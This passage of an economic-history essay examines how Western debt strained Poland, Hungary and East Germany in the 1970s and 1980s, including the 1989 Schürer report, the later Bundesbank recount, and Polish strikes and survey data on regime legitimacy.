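A country can go on borrowing without getting into difficulty if its exports grow as fast as its debt. Whether it manages this depends on its trade balance, the interest rate and the growth of exports. Let *d* be debt divided by yearly exports, *r* the interest rate, and *g* the yearly growth of exports in dollars. The ratio of debt to exports stays the same if

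surplus before interest, as a share of exports = *d*(*r* − *g*)/(1 + *g*)

The surplus before interest is what the country earns abroad minus what it spends there on everything except interest. Each year the debt grows by the interest and shrinks by this surplus. For the ratio of debt to exports to stay the same, the debt must grow at the same rate as exports, *g*, so the surplus must equal last year's debt multiplied by (*r* − *g*). Dividing by this year's exports, which are (1 + *g*) times last year's, gives the formula. If the result is negative, the country can run a deficit of that size without raising the ratio.

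The following figures are illustrative. They assume a debt of three times yearly exports, roughly the position of Poland and Hungary in 1978.

| | Exports grow by 10% a year | Exports do not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate of 6% | deficit of 11% of exports | surplus of 18% |
| Interest rate of 19% | surplus of 25% | surplus of 57% |

With cheap credit and growing exports, the country can spend 11% more abroad than it earns every year without increasing its debt relative to exports. At 19% interest and with no export growth, it must pay creditors 57% of its export earnings to keep that ratio constant. Either the higher interest rate or the loss of export growth alone would have forced it to run a surplus instead of a sustainable deficit. The bloc's debtors faced both at once between 1979 and 1982.

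The same arithmetic suggests that Poland and Hungary were in trouble before interest rates soared. The CIA calculated how much new borrowing each country had left in 1978 after paying interest and repayments, which is roughly its deficit before interest. This was 44% of exports for Poland, 47% for Hungary and 28% for East Germany. These deficits were far above 11%, so the debts would have kept outgrowing exports even if the interest rate had stayed at 6% and exports had kept growing by 10% a year. Milanović half-jokingly credits Paul Volcker, the American central banker who raised interest rates, with ending socialism in Eastern Europe, then adds that the rise only exposed investments that were already failing. The 1978 deficits support the second explanation. But the rise in rates left the governments very little time. To move from a deficit of 44% of exports to a surplus of 57% without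 exporting more, Poland would have had to cut its Western imports by about 70%.

Market economies had debt crises too. In Tyson's comparison of Eastern Europe with newly industrialising countries such as Mexico, Brazil and Korea, every heavy borrower except Korea had one by the early 1980s. Central planning may, however, have made governments slower to react. Between 1975 and 1978, Mexico cut its trade deficit by 76%, Korea by 48% and Brazil by 42%. Poland cut its hard-currency deficit by 30%, while those of Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia grew.

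### Poland stops paying

Gierek's government slowed its borrowing after 1976, but by then the earlier loans were falling due. In 1975 Poland spent 30 cents of every dollar it borrowed on servicing existing debt. By 1978, according to the CIA, it was spending 64 cents, so it had to borrow nearly three dollars to buy one dollar's worth of goods. The government could not easily make households pay for the adjustment, since attempts to raise food prices led to strikes.

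In March 1981 Poland told its creditors that it could not pay on time and asked to postpone payments. According to the IMF, Poland owed money to Western governments and some 500 commercial banks. The governments negotiated through the Paris Club, an informal group of official creditors, and by April they had agreed to postpone about $2.2 billion of principal due that year. The banks formed a task force of 20 leading lenders and took until April 1982 to sign an agreement. German and Austrian banks had the most to lose if Poland stopped paying altogether.

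Writers often say that Poland "defaulted" in 1981. It failed to pay on schedule, but it did not renounce its debts.

A country in this position would normally have turned to the IMF, whose loans also reassure other lenders. Poland could not, because it had left the organisation in March 1950 under Soviet pressure, as the IMF's *Toward Universal Membership* recounts. The declaration of martial law in December 1981 halted the government's quiet talks about rejoining and ended its attempt to obtain emergency credit from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which serves the world's central banks. Poland rejoined the IMF only in 1986, as a later IMF history confirms. Milanović is therefore mistaken in writing that Poland was already a member when it imposed martial law and received nothing for political reasons, although politics did keep it out until 1986.

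The United States responded to martial law with economic sanctions, including the withdrawal of insurance for export credits to Poland. Less than two years earlier, the CIA had considered $4.8 billion in unused government-backed credits Poland's best hope of paying for essential imports. Such credit depended on the goodwill of governments that Jaruzelski had offended by imposing martial law.

Without new loans, Poland could import only what it could pay for. Tyson estimates that Poland's imports from the West fell by about 52% in real terms between 1980 and 1983 and did not recover in 1984. Trade with the rest of the bloc filled some of the gap, but total imports fell by a quarter. Gierek's factories depended on Western parts and materials, so cutting imports also reduced output, including goods for export.

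Despite these sacrifices, the debt kept growing. Poland rescheduled every year from 1981 to 1985, and each agreement reduced its immediate payments but not its debt. Suppose a country owes $25 billion at 9% interest and earns $1 billion a year more from exports than it spends on imports. In the first year it owes $2.25 billion in interest. It pays $1 billion, and its creditors add the remaining $1.25 billion to the debt. The next year it owes interest on the larger sum. After eight years, unpaid interest alone has raised the debt to almost $39 billion.

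These figures are invented, but they resemble the growth of Poland's debt from more than $25 billion in 1980 to about $40 billion in 1989. Exchange rates also increased the debt's dollar value. Tyson estimates that 40–50% of a typical East European country's hard-currency debt was in currencies other than the dollar. In 1986 the dollar lost 26% against the West German mark, which made a debt in marks worth about 35% more in dollars. If a country held 45% of its debt in marks and the rest in dollars, its total debt would have grown by 16% in dollar terms. The burden would have grown by less, because the country's exports to West Germany also earned more dollars.

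### Hungary keeps paying

Hungary began to cut back before it ran out of money. In the summer of 1979 its government raised consumer prices sharply, and Giday reports that real wages stayed below their previous level for two or three years. Over the five years after 1979, the government cut public investment by 5% of GDP.

Even so, Hungary nearly defaulted in 1982. The weakness had been visible in the CIA's figures for 1978, when $4.1 billion of Hungary's $7.5 billion debt was due within a year, well above its yearly exports to non-communist countries. The agency's analysts concluded that Hungary had no immediate problem, because banks normally renewed short-term loans. They had left these loans out of the debt-service ratio for the same reason, which helps to explain why Hungary's ratio looked moderate.

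After Poland and then Romania stopped paying on time, the banks stopped renewing Hungary's loans. According to the IMF, they all tried to withdraw at once, which left the country with almost no foreign exchange by March 1982. In earlier years the Soviet Union would have lent Hungary gold to use as security for a loan, but it no longer offered this help. Moscow's own difficulties were pushing an ally towards the West several years before Gorbachev took power.

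János Fekete, a senior official at the National Bank of Hungary, asked the BIS for $500 million to support the country until it could join the IMF. The head of the BIS, Fritz Leutwiler, telephoned the IMF's managing director, who assured him that Hungary would probably qualify for credit within months. The BIS then lent $100 million in March and $110 million in May. These sums were small compared with Hungary's debts, but the news that central banks were willing to lend calmed other creditors. Hungary joined the IMF in May. After the BIS provided another $300 million in September, Hungary cleared its overdue payments, and in December the IMF approved credits worth about $600 million. Hungary avoided having to reschedule its debts.

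IMF membership restored Hungary's access to credit. Tyson reports that the IMF and the World Bank supplied two thirds of Hungary's new credit in 1982 and 1983, and that commercial lenders would not have provided the rest without the IMF's approval. Hungary could keep its factories supplied. Its imports from outside the bloc were about 2% higher in real terms in 1984 than in 1980, while Poland's had halved. But Hungary had to export much more. Between 1980 and 1983 the volume of its exports to non-socialist countries rose by about 21%, but their dollar value rose by only 4%, mainly because the dollar had strengthened. Cheaper imports offset part of this loss, since the dollar prices of goods priced in marks or francs had also fallen.

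From 1985 the Hungarian government tried to revive growth and began to borrow heavily again. The debt roughly doubled between 1982 and the end of the decade, but Hungary did not receive anything like $10 billion in additional goods. Giday puts its net interest payments after 1979 at about $1 billion a year. That makes around $8 billion from 1982 to 1989, a period in which the debt grew by some $11 billion. The fall of the dollar after 1985 could account for much of the rest. On this rough calculation, Hungary borrowed in the 1980s mostly to pay for what it had borrowed in the 1970s. In October 1987, for example, West Germany granted Hungary a loan of more than a billion marks, and Hungary spent all of it on repayments within a few months.

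Giday estimates that Hungary would have needed a yearly convertible-currency trade surplus of 3–4% of GDP to stop its debt from growing. This is the surplus before interest from the formula above, measured against GDP instead of exports. To produce it, Hungary would have had to send that share of its output abroad each year without getting any goods in return.

Hungarians could not judge how serious the position was because their government had concealed it. In November 1989 the prime minister, Miklós Németh, admitted that the figures on the state's debt had been distorted. The State Audit Office later calculated the deficit the government had hidden in each year and published the results in 1992. The hidden deficits were closely connected to the foreign debt because the National Bank passed most of the money it borrowed abroad to the state budget. Foreign analysts could check Hungary's foreign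 debt against Western banks' records, as the CIA had done, but Hungarian voters and most party members had nothing to check the figures against.

### The price of each course

Rescheduling brought Poland limited relief. The country could postpone part of what it owed each year, but it lost access to new credit and had to halve its Western imports. Hungary kept both its credit and its imports, but it had to pay about $1 billion a year in interest, invest less and restrain wages for years. Hungary's choice clearly did less economic damage in the short run.

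The difference between the two countries was not due to rescheduling alone. Poland's output had started falling in 1979, two years before it stopped paying, and the strikes and martial law caused further losses. Poland was also under sanctions, which were imposed because it banned Solidarity, not because it missed payments. Hungary obtained emergency loans that Poland had sought without success, because Hungary's application to the IMF was still pending. If Poland had also been able to join the IMF in 1982, its imports would probably have fallen less.

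Neither course reduced the debt or saved the government. It is hard to argue that import cuts on the Polish scale were necessary for a regime to fall, since the Hungarian party gave up its monopoly on power in the same year without having imposed them. Both governments, however, remained dependent on Western lenders, who had to keep postponing Poland's payments and renewing Hungary's loans.

In the long run, Poland escaped much of its debt because it owed a large share to Western governments, which could forgive it for political reasons. An essay in New Left Review says that creditors wrote off 70% in 1991, while Milanović mentions about 65%. He also recalls Hungarians complaining that they had to repay everything. Hungary owed its money mainly to private banks, and its new democratic governments kept servicing the debt. According to New Left Review, they offered foreign investors every inducement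 to obtain hard currency. Between 1992 and 1995 Hungary attracted $9.4 billion of foreign investment, almost 6% of GDP, compared with $2.5 billion in the much larger Polish economy. Communist governments had borrowed in the 1970s partly to avoid depending on foreign owners, but in Hungary the resulting debt led their successors to seek foreign owners.

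## East Germany's secret debt report and the later recount

East Germany, unlike Poland, kept up its payments to Western creditors throughout the 1980s, and it did so without joining the IMF, unlike Hungary. The government hid the size of the debt from its citizens, and its economic planners worked from figures that overstated it. In October 1989 five senior officials told the party leadership that the country was close to insolvency. Ten years later the German central bank published a recount that put the debt at less than half the officials' figure.

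### Consumption on credit

Walter Ulbricht, who led East Germany until 1971, had tried to raise the share of output that went into investment. His successor, Erich Honecker, wanted more output to go to consumers. He promised new housing, stable prices and better benefits, and called the programme "the unity of economic and social policy". As Brenke (2009) recounts in *Die Jahre 1989 und 1990*, the government meant to buy Western machinery and pay for it with higher exports, but it mostly bought raw materials, semi-finished goods and farm produce, and borrowed when export earnings fell short. Gerhard Schürer, head of the State Planning Commission, admitted to the party's Central Committee in 1989 that some of the loans had paid for modern equipment, but more had been spent on imports such as grain, which were used up within a year.

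Subsidies to keep prices stable rose steadily from 8 billion East German marks in 1970 to 58 billion in 1989, about a sixth of GDP. By 1978 the country needed new loans to service its old ones, according to Hertle's *Die DDR an die Sowjetunion verkaufen?* (2009). The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered large price increases in 1979 but dropped the idea after the Stasi, the secret police, warned that the increases could provoke counter-revolutionary riots.

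### The crisis of 1982 and the West German credits

When Poland and Romania stopped paying their debts on time, Western banks stopped lending to East Germany as well. The Soviet Union, which needed hard currency after a series of bad harvests, cut its yearly oil deliveries to East Germany from 19 million tonnes to about 17 million. East Germany had been refining some of this oil and selling the products in the West. It kept up those sales and took the whole cut from supplies to its own factories and households.

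The government now exported whatever it could sell for cash. In the first half of 1982 it diverted 68,500 refrigerators, 351,000 bicycle tyres and almost the entire output of motorcycles from its own shops to export. It had already used up the state's production reserves of copper, tin and natural rubber in 1981. A secret Stasi study of January 1982, which Hertle reprints in part, put debt service in 1981 at 160% of export earnings from the West. The study found no way for the country to rescue itself. It proposed that the Soviet Union take over about 20 billion valuta marks (VM) of the debt. The valuta mark was East Germany's accounting unit for Western trade and was equal to one West German mark. East Germany would repay Moscow in goods and give up most of its trade with the West. When Schürer read the study more than twenty years later, he called the proposal absolute idiocy.

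The rescue came from West Germany. Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski ran Commercial Coordination, or KoKo, an agency that earned hard currency outside the economic plan. In June 1983 he told Franz Josef Strauß, the conservative premier of Bavaria, on Honecker's behalf that East Germany would seal itself off if West Germany restricted trade. West German banks lent DM 1 billion in 1983 and DM 950 million in 1984. The federal government guaranteed both loans, taking as security the annual fee it paid East Germany for transit traffic to West Berlin. It also paid about DM 1 billion more, mostly for the release of 4,905 political prisoners and the emigration of more than 45,000 other people.

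According to Hertle, East Germany deposited most of this money in Western banks rather than spending it, and its credit recovered because lenders could see that it had cash. The loans therefore raised gross debt much more than net debt, and an official who knew about the loans but not the deposits would have overestimated the country's net debt.

Other West German payments also helped. Volze (1999), in *Entstehung, Bewältigung und Folgen der Devisenverschuldung der DDR*, calculates that the money East Germany received for political reasons equalled 12% to 50% of its hard-currency export earnings. Few other debtors had a richer neighbour with such strong reasons to keep paying. Volze also thinks the emergency measures of the early 1980s did lasting damage to the economy.

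The respite lasted until the oil price fell in 1986. East Germany had converted power stations and boilers from oil to lignite so that it could sell more oil products abroad, and those products now earned much less. In 1988 Schürer proposed cuts in subsidies and in spending on microelectronics. Günter Mittag, the party secretary for the economy, attacked the proposals, and the Politburo rejected them. According to Brenke, the planners told an inner circle of the Politburo on 16 May 1989 that the debt was growing by DM 500 million a month and that the country would be unable to pay in 1991.

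Honecker had some reason to distrust such forecasts. Early in 1979 the president of the state bank had predicted insolvency by the second quarter of that year, and the Stasi had predicted it again in January 1982, but the country had survived both times.

### The paper of 30 October 1989

Six days after Honecker's removal, the Politburo commissioned an analysis of the economy, and its new leader, Egon Krenz, asked for an unvarnished picture. Schürer, Beil and colleagues (1989) delivered *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen* on 30 October. Besides Schürer, the authors were Gerhard Beil, the minister for foreign trade; Schalck; Ernst Höfner, the finance minister; and Arno Donda, the head of the statistical office. They numbered the copies, which recipients had to destroy by the end of the year. Their main figures were these:

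| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Debt to non-socialist countries | VM 2 billion (1970) | VM 49 billion (1989) |
| Accumulation rate | 29% (1970) | 21% (1989 plan) |
| Productive investment, share of national income | 16.1% (1970) | 9.9% (1988) |
| Industrial equipment, share worn out | 47.1% (1975) | 53.8% (1988) |
| Construction equipment, share worn out | 49% (1975) | 67% (1988) |
| State budget's debt to the banking system | 12 billion marks (1970) | 123 billion marks (1988) |

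Productive investment here means investment in industry, farming, construction and transport. The share going to housing and other "non-productive" uses had stayed at about 9%, so the whole fall in the accumulation rate came from the productive sectors.

Schürer and colleagues still overstated the government's record on housing. They credited it with more than three million homes built or modernised since 1970, in line with the inflated figures that the statistical office corrected a few months later.

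The secret report put the debt-service ratio for 1989 at 150%, against an international rule of thumb of 25%. Planned hard-currency income would cover only about 35% of the year's hard-currency spending, with loans and other sources covering the rest. But a ratio above 100% does not make a country insolvent as long as lenders keep replacing the loans that fall due. East Germany had earlier got through a ratio of 160% when banks were refusing to lend. In 1989 banks were willing to lend, and Brenke notes that the country could borrow more than ever before.

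The forecast for 1990 was simple. The debt stood at VM 49 billion. Interest and other costs would add a little over 8 billion, and an export surplus of 0.3–0.5 billion would take a little away:

49 + 8 − 0.4 ≈ 57

To stop the debt from growing, East Germany would have had to raise its export surplus by nearly VM 8 billion in a single year. Schürer and colleagues estimated that this would take goods worth 30 billion East German marks, as much as the planned growth of national income over three years. The amount in East German marks was so large because of the conversion rate. According to Brenke, earning one West German mark cost East Germany 2.4 of its own marks in 1980 and 4.3 in 1989.

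The most famous conclusion Schürer and his colleagues drew from the 30 billion marks was that consumption would have to fall by 25–30%, which would make the country ungovernable. They did not show how they reached that percentage. A Stasi general who had read the paper put national income at about 250 billion marks. With an accumulation rate of 21%, total consumption would have been around 200 billion, so a cut of 30 billion would have been only 15%. The higher percentage fits better if they meant only goods sold to households, which other figures in the paper suggest were worth at most about 125 billion marks. Even a 15% cut in one year would have been severe, and shoppers would have noticed the missing goods more than any change in total consumption. Schürer and his colleagues added that the cut would not solve the problem, because industry could not produce that many goods fit for export.

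### The interest rate in the forecast

Interest and costs of 8 billion on a debt of 49 billion amount to more than 16% a year. In 1989, banks were lending to one another at roughly 9% in dollars and 7% in West German marks. East Germany would have paid a margin above those rates, and the 8 billion included fees, but neither explains a rate about twice as high.

The longer forecast has the same peculiarity. Schürer and colleagues listed the export surpluses that would keep the country solvent until 1995, together with the resulting debt. These two rows give the interest and costs, which must equal the surplus plus the increase in debt. All sums are in billions of valuta marks.

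| Year | Export surplus | Debt at year's end | Implied interest and costs | As % of debt at start of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2.0 | 55.5 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 1991 | 4.6 | 62.0 | 11.1 | 20 |
| 1992 | 6.7 | 63.0 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 1993 | 9.2 | 62.0 | 8.2 | 13 |
| 1994 | 10.2 | 60.0 | 8.2 | 13 |
| 1995 | 11.3 | 57.0 | 8.3 | 14 |

On this forecast, East Germany would send VM 44 billion more in goods to the West than it received, yet its debt would still grow by VM 8 billion. The surplus for 1995 alone would nearly equal its total exports to non-socialist countries in 1989. Schürer and colleagues saw no realistic prospect of such surpluses.

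The result depends heavily on the interest rate. If the debt had really been VM 49 billion but had carried 8% annual interest, the same surpluses would have reduced it to about 27 billion by 1995. Interest in 1990 would have come to about 3.9 billion, and the extra exports needed to stop the debt growing would have been less than half as large. East Germany would still have found these surpluses hard to achieve, but a government could have presented the plan as feasible.

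According to Brenke, who draws on the Bundesbank, the rate was so high because East Germany's financial institutions reported more interest to the planners than they paid. After the 1982 crisis, they wanted a cash reserve in case banks stopped lending again, and they hid it so that the planners would not spend it. They also hoped that a bleak payments forecast would discourage politicians from ordering more imports. If the planners carried the inflated payments into their forecasts, that would explain the implied rates of 12–20%.

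### The recount

In August 1999 the Deutsche Bundesbank, the German central bank, published a reconstruction of East Germany's balance of payments from 1975 to 1989. Its usually quoted figure for net debt at the end of 1989 is DM 19.9 billion, about 40% of the VM 49 billion reported to the Politburo. Estimates had already fallen before this study. A 1995 contribution to the German periodical Zwie-Gespräch put the debt to Western countries at around VM 30 billion. A footnote in *Ausserordentlicher Parteitag SED PDS DDR Protokoll Beratungen 1989*, an edition of the records of the party's last congress, calls the often-quoted total of DM 40 billion considerably exaggerated.

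Inflated interest can account for part of the gap. Suppose planners start with a debt of VM 28 billion, roughly their figure for the first half of the 1980s, and exports and imports balance. If they believe the interest rate is 13% a year, they will record a debt of almost 52 billion after five years. If the real rate is 8%, the country will owe 41 billion, and the difference of about 10 billion will be in accounts the planners cannot see. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that inflated interest over a few years would explain perhaps a third of a VM 29 billion gap.

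Undisclosed assets abroad are the other explanation for the gap. Brenke writes that the Central Committee was lied to in the autumn of 1989, when its members were told about the debts but not about these assets, which were kept strictly secret. He cites Schürer's later testimony to a parliamentary inquiry. KoKo was well placed to hold such money because it traded outside the plan. The 1982 Stasi study also mentions that Honecker had used special hard-currency income to cover a cash shortage. Brenke does not say how much of the gap came from hidden assets and how much from false interest payments.

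It is therefore hard to say who was deceived. The planners may have believed in the interest payments the banks reported to them. Schalck, however, signed the paper as head of KoKo, and he must have known about at least some of the money it held. The planners and Schalck also had a case to make. Hertle found notes in which Schürer, before Honecker's fall, had planned both the change of leader and a secret approach to West Germany afterwards. A total that left out the reserves made that approach look unavoidable.

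The Bundesbank's figure for net debt, DM 19.9 billion, makes the 1990 problem much smaller. Interest at 8% would be about DM 1.6 billion. To keep the debt constant, East Germany would have had to raise its expected export surplus by about DM 1.2 billion. At the paper's conversion rate, that meant giving up goods worth about 5 billion East German marks, a sixth of the paper's 30 billion, so consumption would have had to fall by around 4–5% instead of 25–30%.

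Brenke concludes that East Germany was not bankrupt in 1989, and Volze agrees that acute insolvency neither triggered nor accompanied that year's upheaval. But the country could still have run out of cash if all its lenders had withdrawn at once, as they did from Hungary in 1982. Tens of thousands of East Germans were leaving in October 1989, and bankers could not have been sure who would govern the country a year later. If lenders had withdrawn, the reserves would have let the government keep paying its debts for a while, probably some months.

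### Old factories and expensive chips

Some writers have used the recount to defend the East German economy as a whole. In *„Unsterbliche“ DDR-Legenden?*, Mai lists the claim that the Schürer report proved bankruptcy inevitable among several "legends" that he says West German historians and economists spread about a run-down country. He has a point about the bankruptcy. But the rest of the report does not depend on the foreign debt, and nobody had a similar motive to exaggerate the age of the machines.

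By 1988 East Germany was investing only 22% more in its productive sectors than in 1970, while spending on housing and other non-productive uses had doubled. Schürer and colleagues put labour productivity 40% below West Germany's. Kleine, the general who headed the Stasi's economic department, told his staff on 27 October 1989 that modernising industry would cost 500 billion marks, or two years of national income. He did not expect it to be finished within five years. That sum was nearly seventeen times the 30 billion marks that supposedly made the country ungovernable, though the government could have spread the cost over a much longer period.

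The money that did go into new technology brought poor returns. A Politburo member told the Central Committee that a 256-kilobit memory chip cost 534 marks to make in East Germany and sold on the world market for four or five valuta marks. Microelectronics subsidies came to more than 3 billion marks a year. Brenke partly excuses this spending, because a Western embargo kept advanced electronics out of the bloc, and printing presses without electronic controls would soon have been unsellable. But simple products also lost money, with exported bedroom furniture bringing in 19 pfennigs for every mark it cost.

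Brenke sums this up as a population living beyond its means. Between 1985 and 1989 the supply of consumer goods grew by 4.0% a year and national income by 3.6%, according to official figures that probably overstate both. Foreign loans had covered the difference in the 1970s, but Hertle argues that in the 1980s it was covered mainly by cutting investment. The Bundesbank's recount therefore lowers the figure for East Germany's foreign debt but not the cost of letting its factories wear out. Hertle judges that the Western debt, which had seemed insoluble to the party leaders, turned out to be the smallest of the problems that united Germany inherited.

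### What leaders did with the wrong figure

The mistaken debt figure made default look imminent, and an imminent default, unlike worn-out factories, forces a government to act by a particular date. Schürer and colleagues ruled out a deep cut in living standards because people would not accept it, and ruled out rescheduling the debt because they expected the IMF to dictate privatisation, an end to subsidies and free imports. They wrote that East Germany could still have recovered by its own efforts in 1985 but no longer had that chance.

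Schürer and his colleagues therefore turned to West Germany. They proposed new loans of VM 2–3 billion, secured by the transit fees for 1996–99, and wide cooperation with Western companies. Hertle found that Schürer was privately thinking of another VM 8–10 billion in investment credit, which the paper does not mention. In return for West German help, the government would tell Bonn that closer cooperation could make the existing form of the border superfluous before the end of the century. On 31 October, Schürer urged the Politburo to make the offer soon, since the Politburo would lose the initiative once crowds in the streets or factories were demanding the same thing. At that meeting, someone crossed out the passage about the border by hand in the working copy. Krenz took the debt figures to Moscow the next day.

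The false figure could matter only to Honecker's successors, after the exodus and the protests had already forced him out. It cannot explain why people demonstrated or left, because they had never seen it, and Honecker himself had ignored such warnings for years. His successors were deciding whether they could wait out the crisis, and they believed that the money would run out first. Had they known about the reserves and the true interest rate, they could have held out longer without Bonn's help, though they probably could not have used the time well while their workforce was leaving.

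If this is right, debt weakened the East German leadership in 1989 through the effects of the 1982 cash shortage. That shortage led bankers to hide money from politicians, who by 1989 believed there was none. The Wall opened nine days after the Politburo discussed the paper, before the government could offer to remove it in return for credit. Hans Modrow, the new head of government, asked Bonn for credit anyway, and Bonn refused.

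## Surveys and strikes as evidence of lost economic legitimacy

East Germans never saw the debt figures that alarmed their leaders, and Hungarians saw false ones. If economic decline turned people against communist rule, it did so through things they noticed for themselves, such as prices, queues and what their relatives in the West could buy. Opinion surveys and strikes over food prices are the best surviving evidence of how they reacted.

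### The argument and its doubters

According to the theory of performance legitimacy, governments promised rising living standards in return for compliance, slower growth kept them from delivering, and people became less willing to comply. Any of these claims could be wrong. For example, living standards might stagnate in a country where nobody had accepted such a bargain, or people might stop complying for reasons unrelated to living standards.

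Some scholars made the argument well before 1989. Terry (1984) identified three strains on the region's stability: faltering economies, the changes of leader in Moscow, and those soon due in most East European capitals. Terry thought the economic strain went deeper than slow growth because the ruling parties had wasted the chance to modernise with Western credit.

Many scholars had concluded from the economic slowdown that a "legitimacy crisis" was near. White (1986), in *Economic Performance and Communist Legitimacy*, called this premature and probably misconceived, because communist parties could also gain support by consulting people. He examined four ways of doing so: elections, recruitment into the party, official associations, and letters to officials and newspapers. The collapse three years later does not refute his argument, since it may have had other causes, but the argument implies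 that people felt consulted, and surveys can test that.

There may have been no bargain at all. People can strike a bargain only if they are free to refuse it, and citizens of a one-party state were not. They may have kept quiet out of fear or habit, or because they saw no alternative. In that case, "social pact" is only the scholars' name for that silence. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because once the outcome is known, any earlier complaint about food can be taken as evidence of a broken pact. Walder (1994), in *The decline of communist power*, finds it ironic how easily scholars looking back could identify stagnation, consumer deprivation and cynicism as the roots of the change.

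If there was a bargain, however, governments should have been afraid to break it, and people should have protested when governments broke it.

### Polish food prices

Polish governments set food prices themselves, so everyone knew whom to blame when prices rose. Governments tried to raise them in 1970, 1976, 1980 and 1988, and strikes followed each time.

| Rise | What went up | Who struck | What the government did |
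|---|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | Food, including meat by about 18% | Baltic shipyard workers, then textile workers in Łódź | Shot more than 40 people, changed its leader, withdrew the rises in February 1971 |
| June 1976 | Food, including meat by about 70% and sugar by 100% | Workers in Radom, Ursus, Płock and elsewhere | Withdrew the rises within a day, then punished strikers |
| July 1980 | Meat, partly by moving better cuts to dearer shops | Workers around Lublin, then in Gdańsk, Szczecin and Silesia | Raised wages, then accepted an independent union |
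| February 1988 | Food, by about 40% | Transport, steel and shipyard workers in spring, miners and dockers in August | Raised some wages, broke one strike by force, then offered talks |

Workers learned from the first two retreats that the government would give way, and they also learned how to strike. In 1970 many had marched on party buildings, where troops and police could fire on them, but in 1980 they stayed inside their factories. After the arrests and dismissals of 1976, a group of intellectuals had founded the Workers' Defence Committee to help the victims, so the strikers of 1980 had advisers and contacts in other towns.

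The Polish government learned to postpone price rises, which made each one harder. It kept food prices almost frozen after 1971 while wages rose quickly, and by 1976 it wanted an increase in meat prices about four times as large as the one in 1970. In 1980 it tried to disguise the increase as a change in where certain cuts were sold. It clearly believed it had promised cheap food, since it went to such trouble to delay and disguise price rises. East Germany's leaders believed the same when they dropped their own planned price rises in 1979.

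By 1980 the strikers' demands went beyond prices. The first of the 21 demands at Gdańsk was for free trade unions. It is quite plausible that a broken promise about meat led to this demand because the workers had decided they could not hold the government to any promise without a union of their own. They had won in 1971 and 1976 and were facing the same problem again.

But breaking the bargain was not always enough to cause unrest. The government raised food prices far more steeply in early 1982, under martial law, and consumer prices roughly doubled that year, but nothing like the strikes of 1980 followed. Hungary's price rises of 1979 did not lead to a wave of strikes either. Strikes seem to have depended less on how much workers lost than on whether they were organised and what they thought the police would do.

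In November 1987 the Polish government tried to renegotiate with the public by holding a referendum on economic reform, warning voters to expect two or three difficult years. About two thirds of those who voted approved, but a third of the electorate did not vote. The yes votes therefore came to only 44% of eligible voters, short of the majority the rules required. White had seen this kind of consultation as a source of support, but it left the government weaker. The government went ahead with smaller price rises than it had planned. The strikes that followed in 1988 were much smaller than those of 1980, yet the government agreed to talk to Solidarity.

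### What Poles told interviewers

Sociologists at the Polish Academy of Sciences ran a series of national surveys called "Polacy" ("Poles"). Adamski and Jasiewicz (1989), in *Dynamika postaw kontestacyjnych*, compared the answers of 1,911 people in 1984 with those of 2,349 people at the turn of 1987 and 1988, a few months before the first strikes. Respondents could say that an institution or public figure definitely deserved trust, rather did, rather did not or definitely did not, or that it was "hard to say". The table shows the combined percentage who gave either of the two positive answers.

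| | Trust, 1984 | Trust, 1987–88 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Communist party | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Jaruzelski | 54.3 | 67.9 |
| Solidarity | 12.7 | 25.0 |
| Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader | 40.7 | 34.0 |

Reported trust in the Polish government was higher just before the strikes than in 1984, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government fell because it had lost people's trust. The economy was growing again by then, so the increase may support the idea that people judge governments by results. But if so, the regime gave up power while its performance legitimacy was recovering.

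All of the increase in trust in the government came from people who "rather" trusted it, while the share who definitely trusted it fell from 18.3% to 15.8%. Solidarity's gain is also uncertain, because the interviewers asked about "underground" Solidarity in 1984 and "delegalised" Solidarity in the later survey, and saying one trusts a "delegalised" union sounds less like admitting a crime. Nearly a third of respondents found it hard to say whether they trusted the union.

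National averages also don't show where the opponents were, which matters because a minority can stop a country's exports if enough of its members work in the shipyards and mines. In *Polacy 1980-1984*, Adamski, Białecki and colleagues (1986) divided the respondents of 1984 into a quarter who supported the political order, a quarter who opposed it and a half with moderate or unformed views. Occupation made little difference, but opposition was somewhat more common among skilled workers, technicians and graduates, and in large industrial towns.

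In the same surveys, Adamski and colleagues found that the people who most wanted a say in politics and the economy were not generally those who felt most deprived. This gives little support to the idea that the poorest turned against the regime first. Housing was the most common unmet need, and the need for it was almost unrelated to a person's job or income. The team suggested that people's values, rather than their interests, shaped their political views, especially where they saw no way of improving their material position. If so, economic failure may have mattered indirectly, by making it pointless to concentrate on getting richer.

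Among Poles surveyed, support for giving the party a stronger role fell from 32.8% in 1980 to 20.4% in 1981, then rose to 28.3% in 1984. Opinions about pay changed much more. Between 1981 and 1984, the share who wanted to cap the highest earnings fell from 78.7% to 56.1%, while the share who wanted pay to vary strongly with qualifications rose from 61.9% to 80.8%. Many Poles were giving up the egalitarian principles of the planned economy while their opinion of the party was recovering slightly.

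Rychard (2014), writing about the "Polacy" data, uses the philosopher Agnes Heller's test, by which a system loses its legitimacy when some party members stop believing in it and an alternative appears. Both had happened in Poland, where part of the membership accepted proposals for a more pluralist system. Rychard also thought this might allow the authorities and society to reach an agreement, since some people on both sides now wanted similar reforms.

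Economic grievances did become more visible. In the later group, 12.3% of those who saw a social conflict in Poland said it was between the poor and the rich, an answer that had hardly appeared in 1984. Adamski and Jasiewicz connect this with the long crisis and widening income differences. But 46.3% said the conflict was between the authorities and society. The two sociologists also asked whether anyone could have predicted the 1988 strikes from their results, and admitted that any answer written afterwards would suffer from hindsight.

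### What fear does to the answers

People who distrust an interviewer may pretend to be loyal. Let *s* be the share of respondents who really support the government and *f* the share of all the others who pretend to. Then

reported support = *s* + *f*(1 − *s*)

If 40% of respondents are loyal and half of the rest pretend to be, a survey will show 70% support. If real support then falls to 20% and fear still makes half of the rest pretend, the survey will show 60%. Both figures are far too high, but the trend can still be informative because it has the right direction, even though it shows a fall of 10 points instead of 20.

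The trend in reported support can also mislead if fear changes. Suppose real support stays at 20%, while the share of everyone else who pretend to support the government drops from 50% to 30%. Reported support then falls from 60% to 44%, although nobody has changed their mind. The distinction hardly matters for the government, which relied on fear as well as belief. But it matters a great deal for the economic explanation, because empty shops may well change what people think of a government but are much less likely to make anyone less afraid of it.

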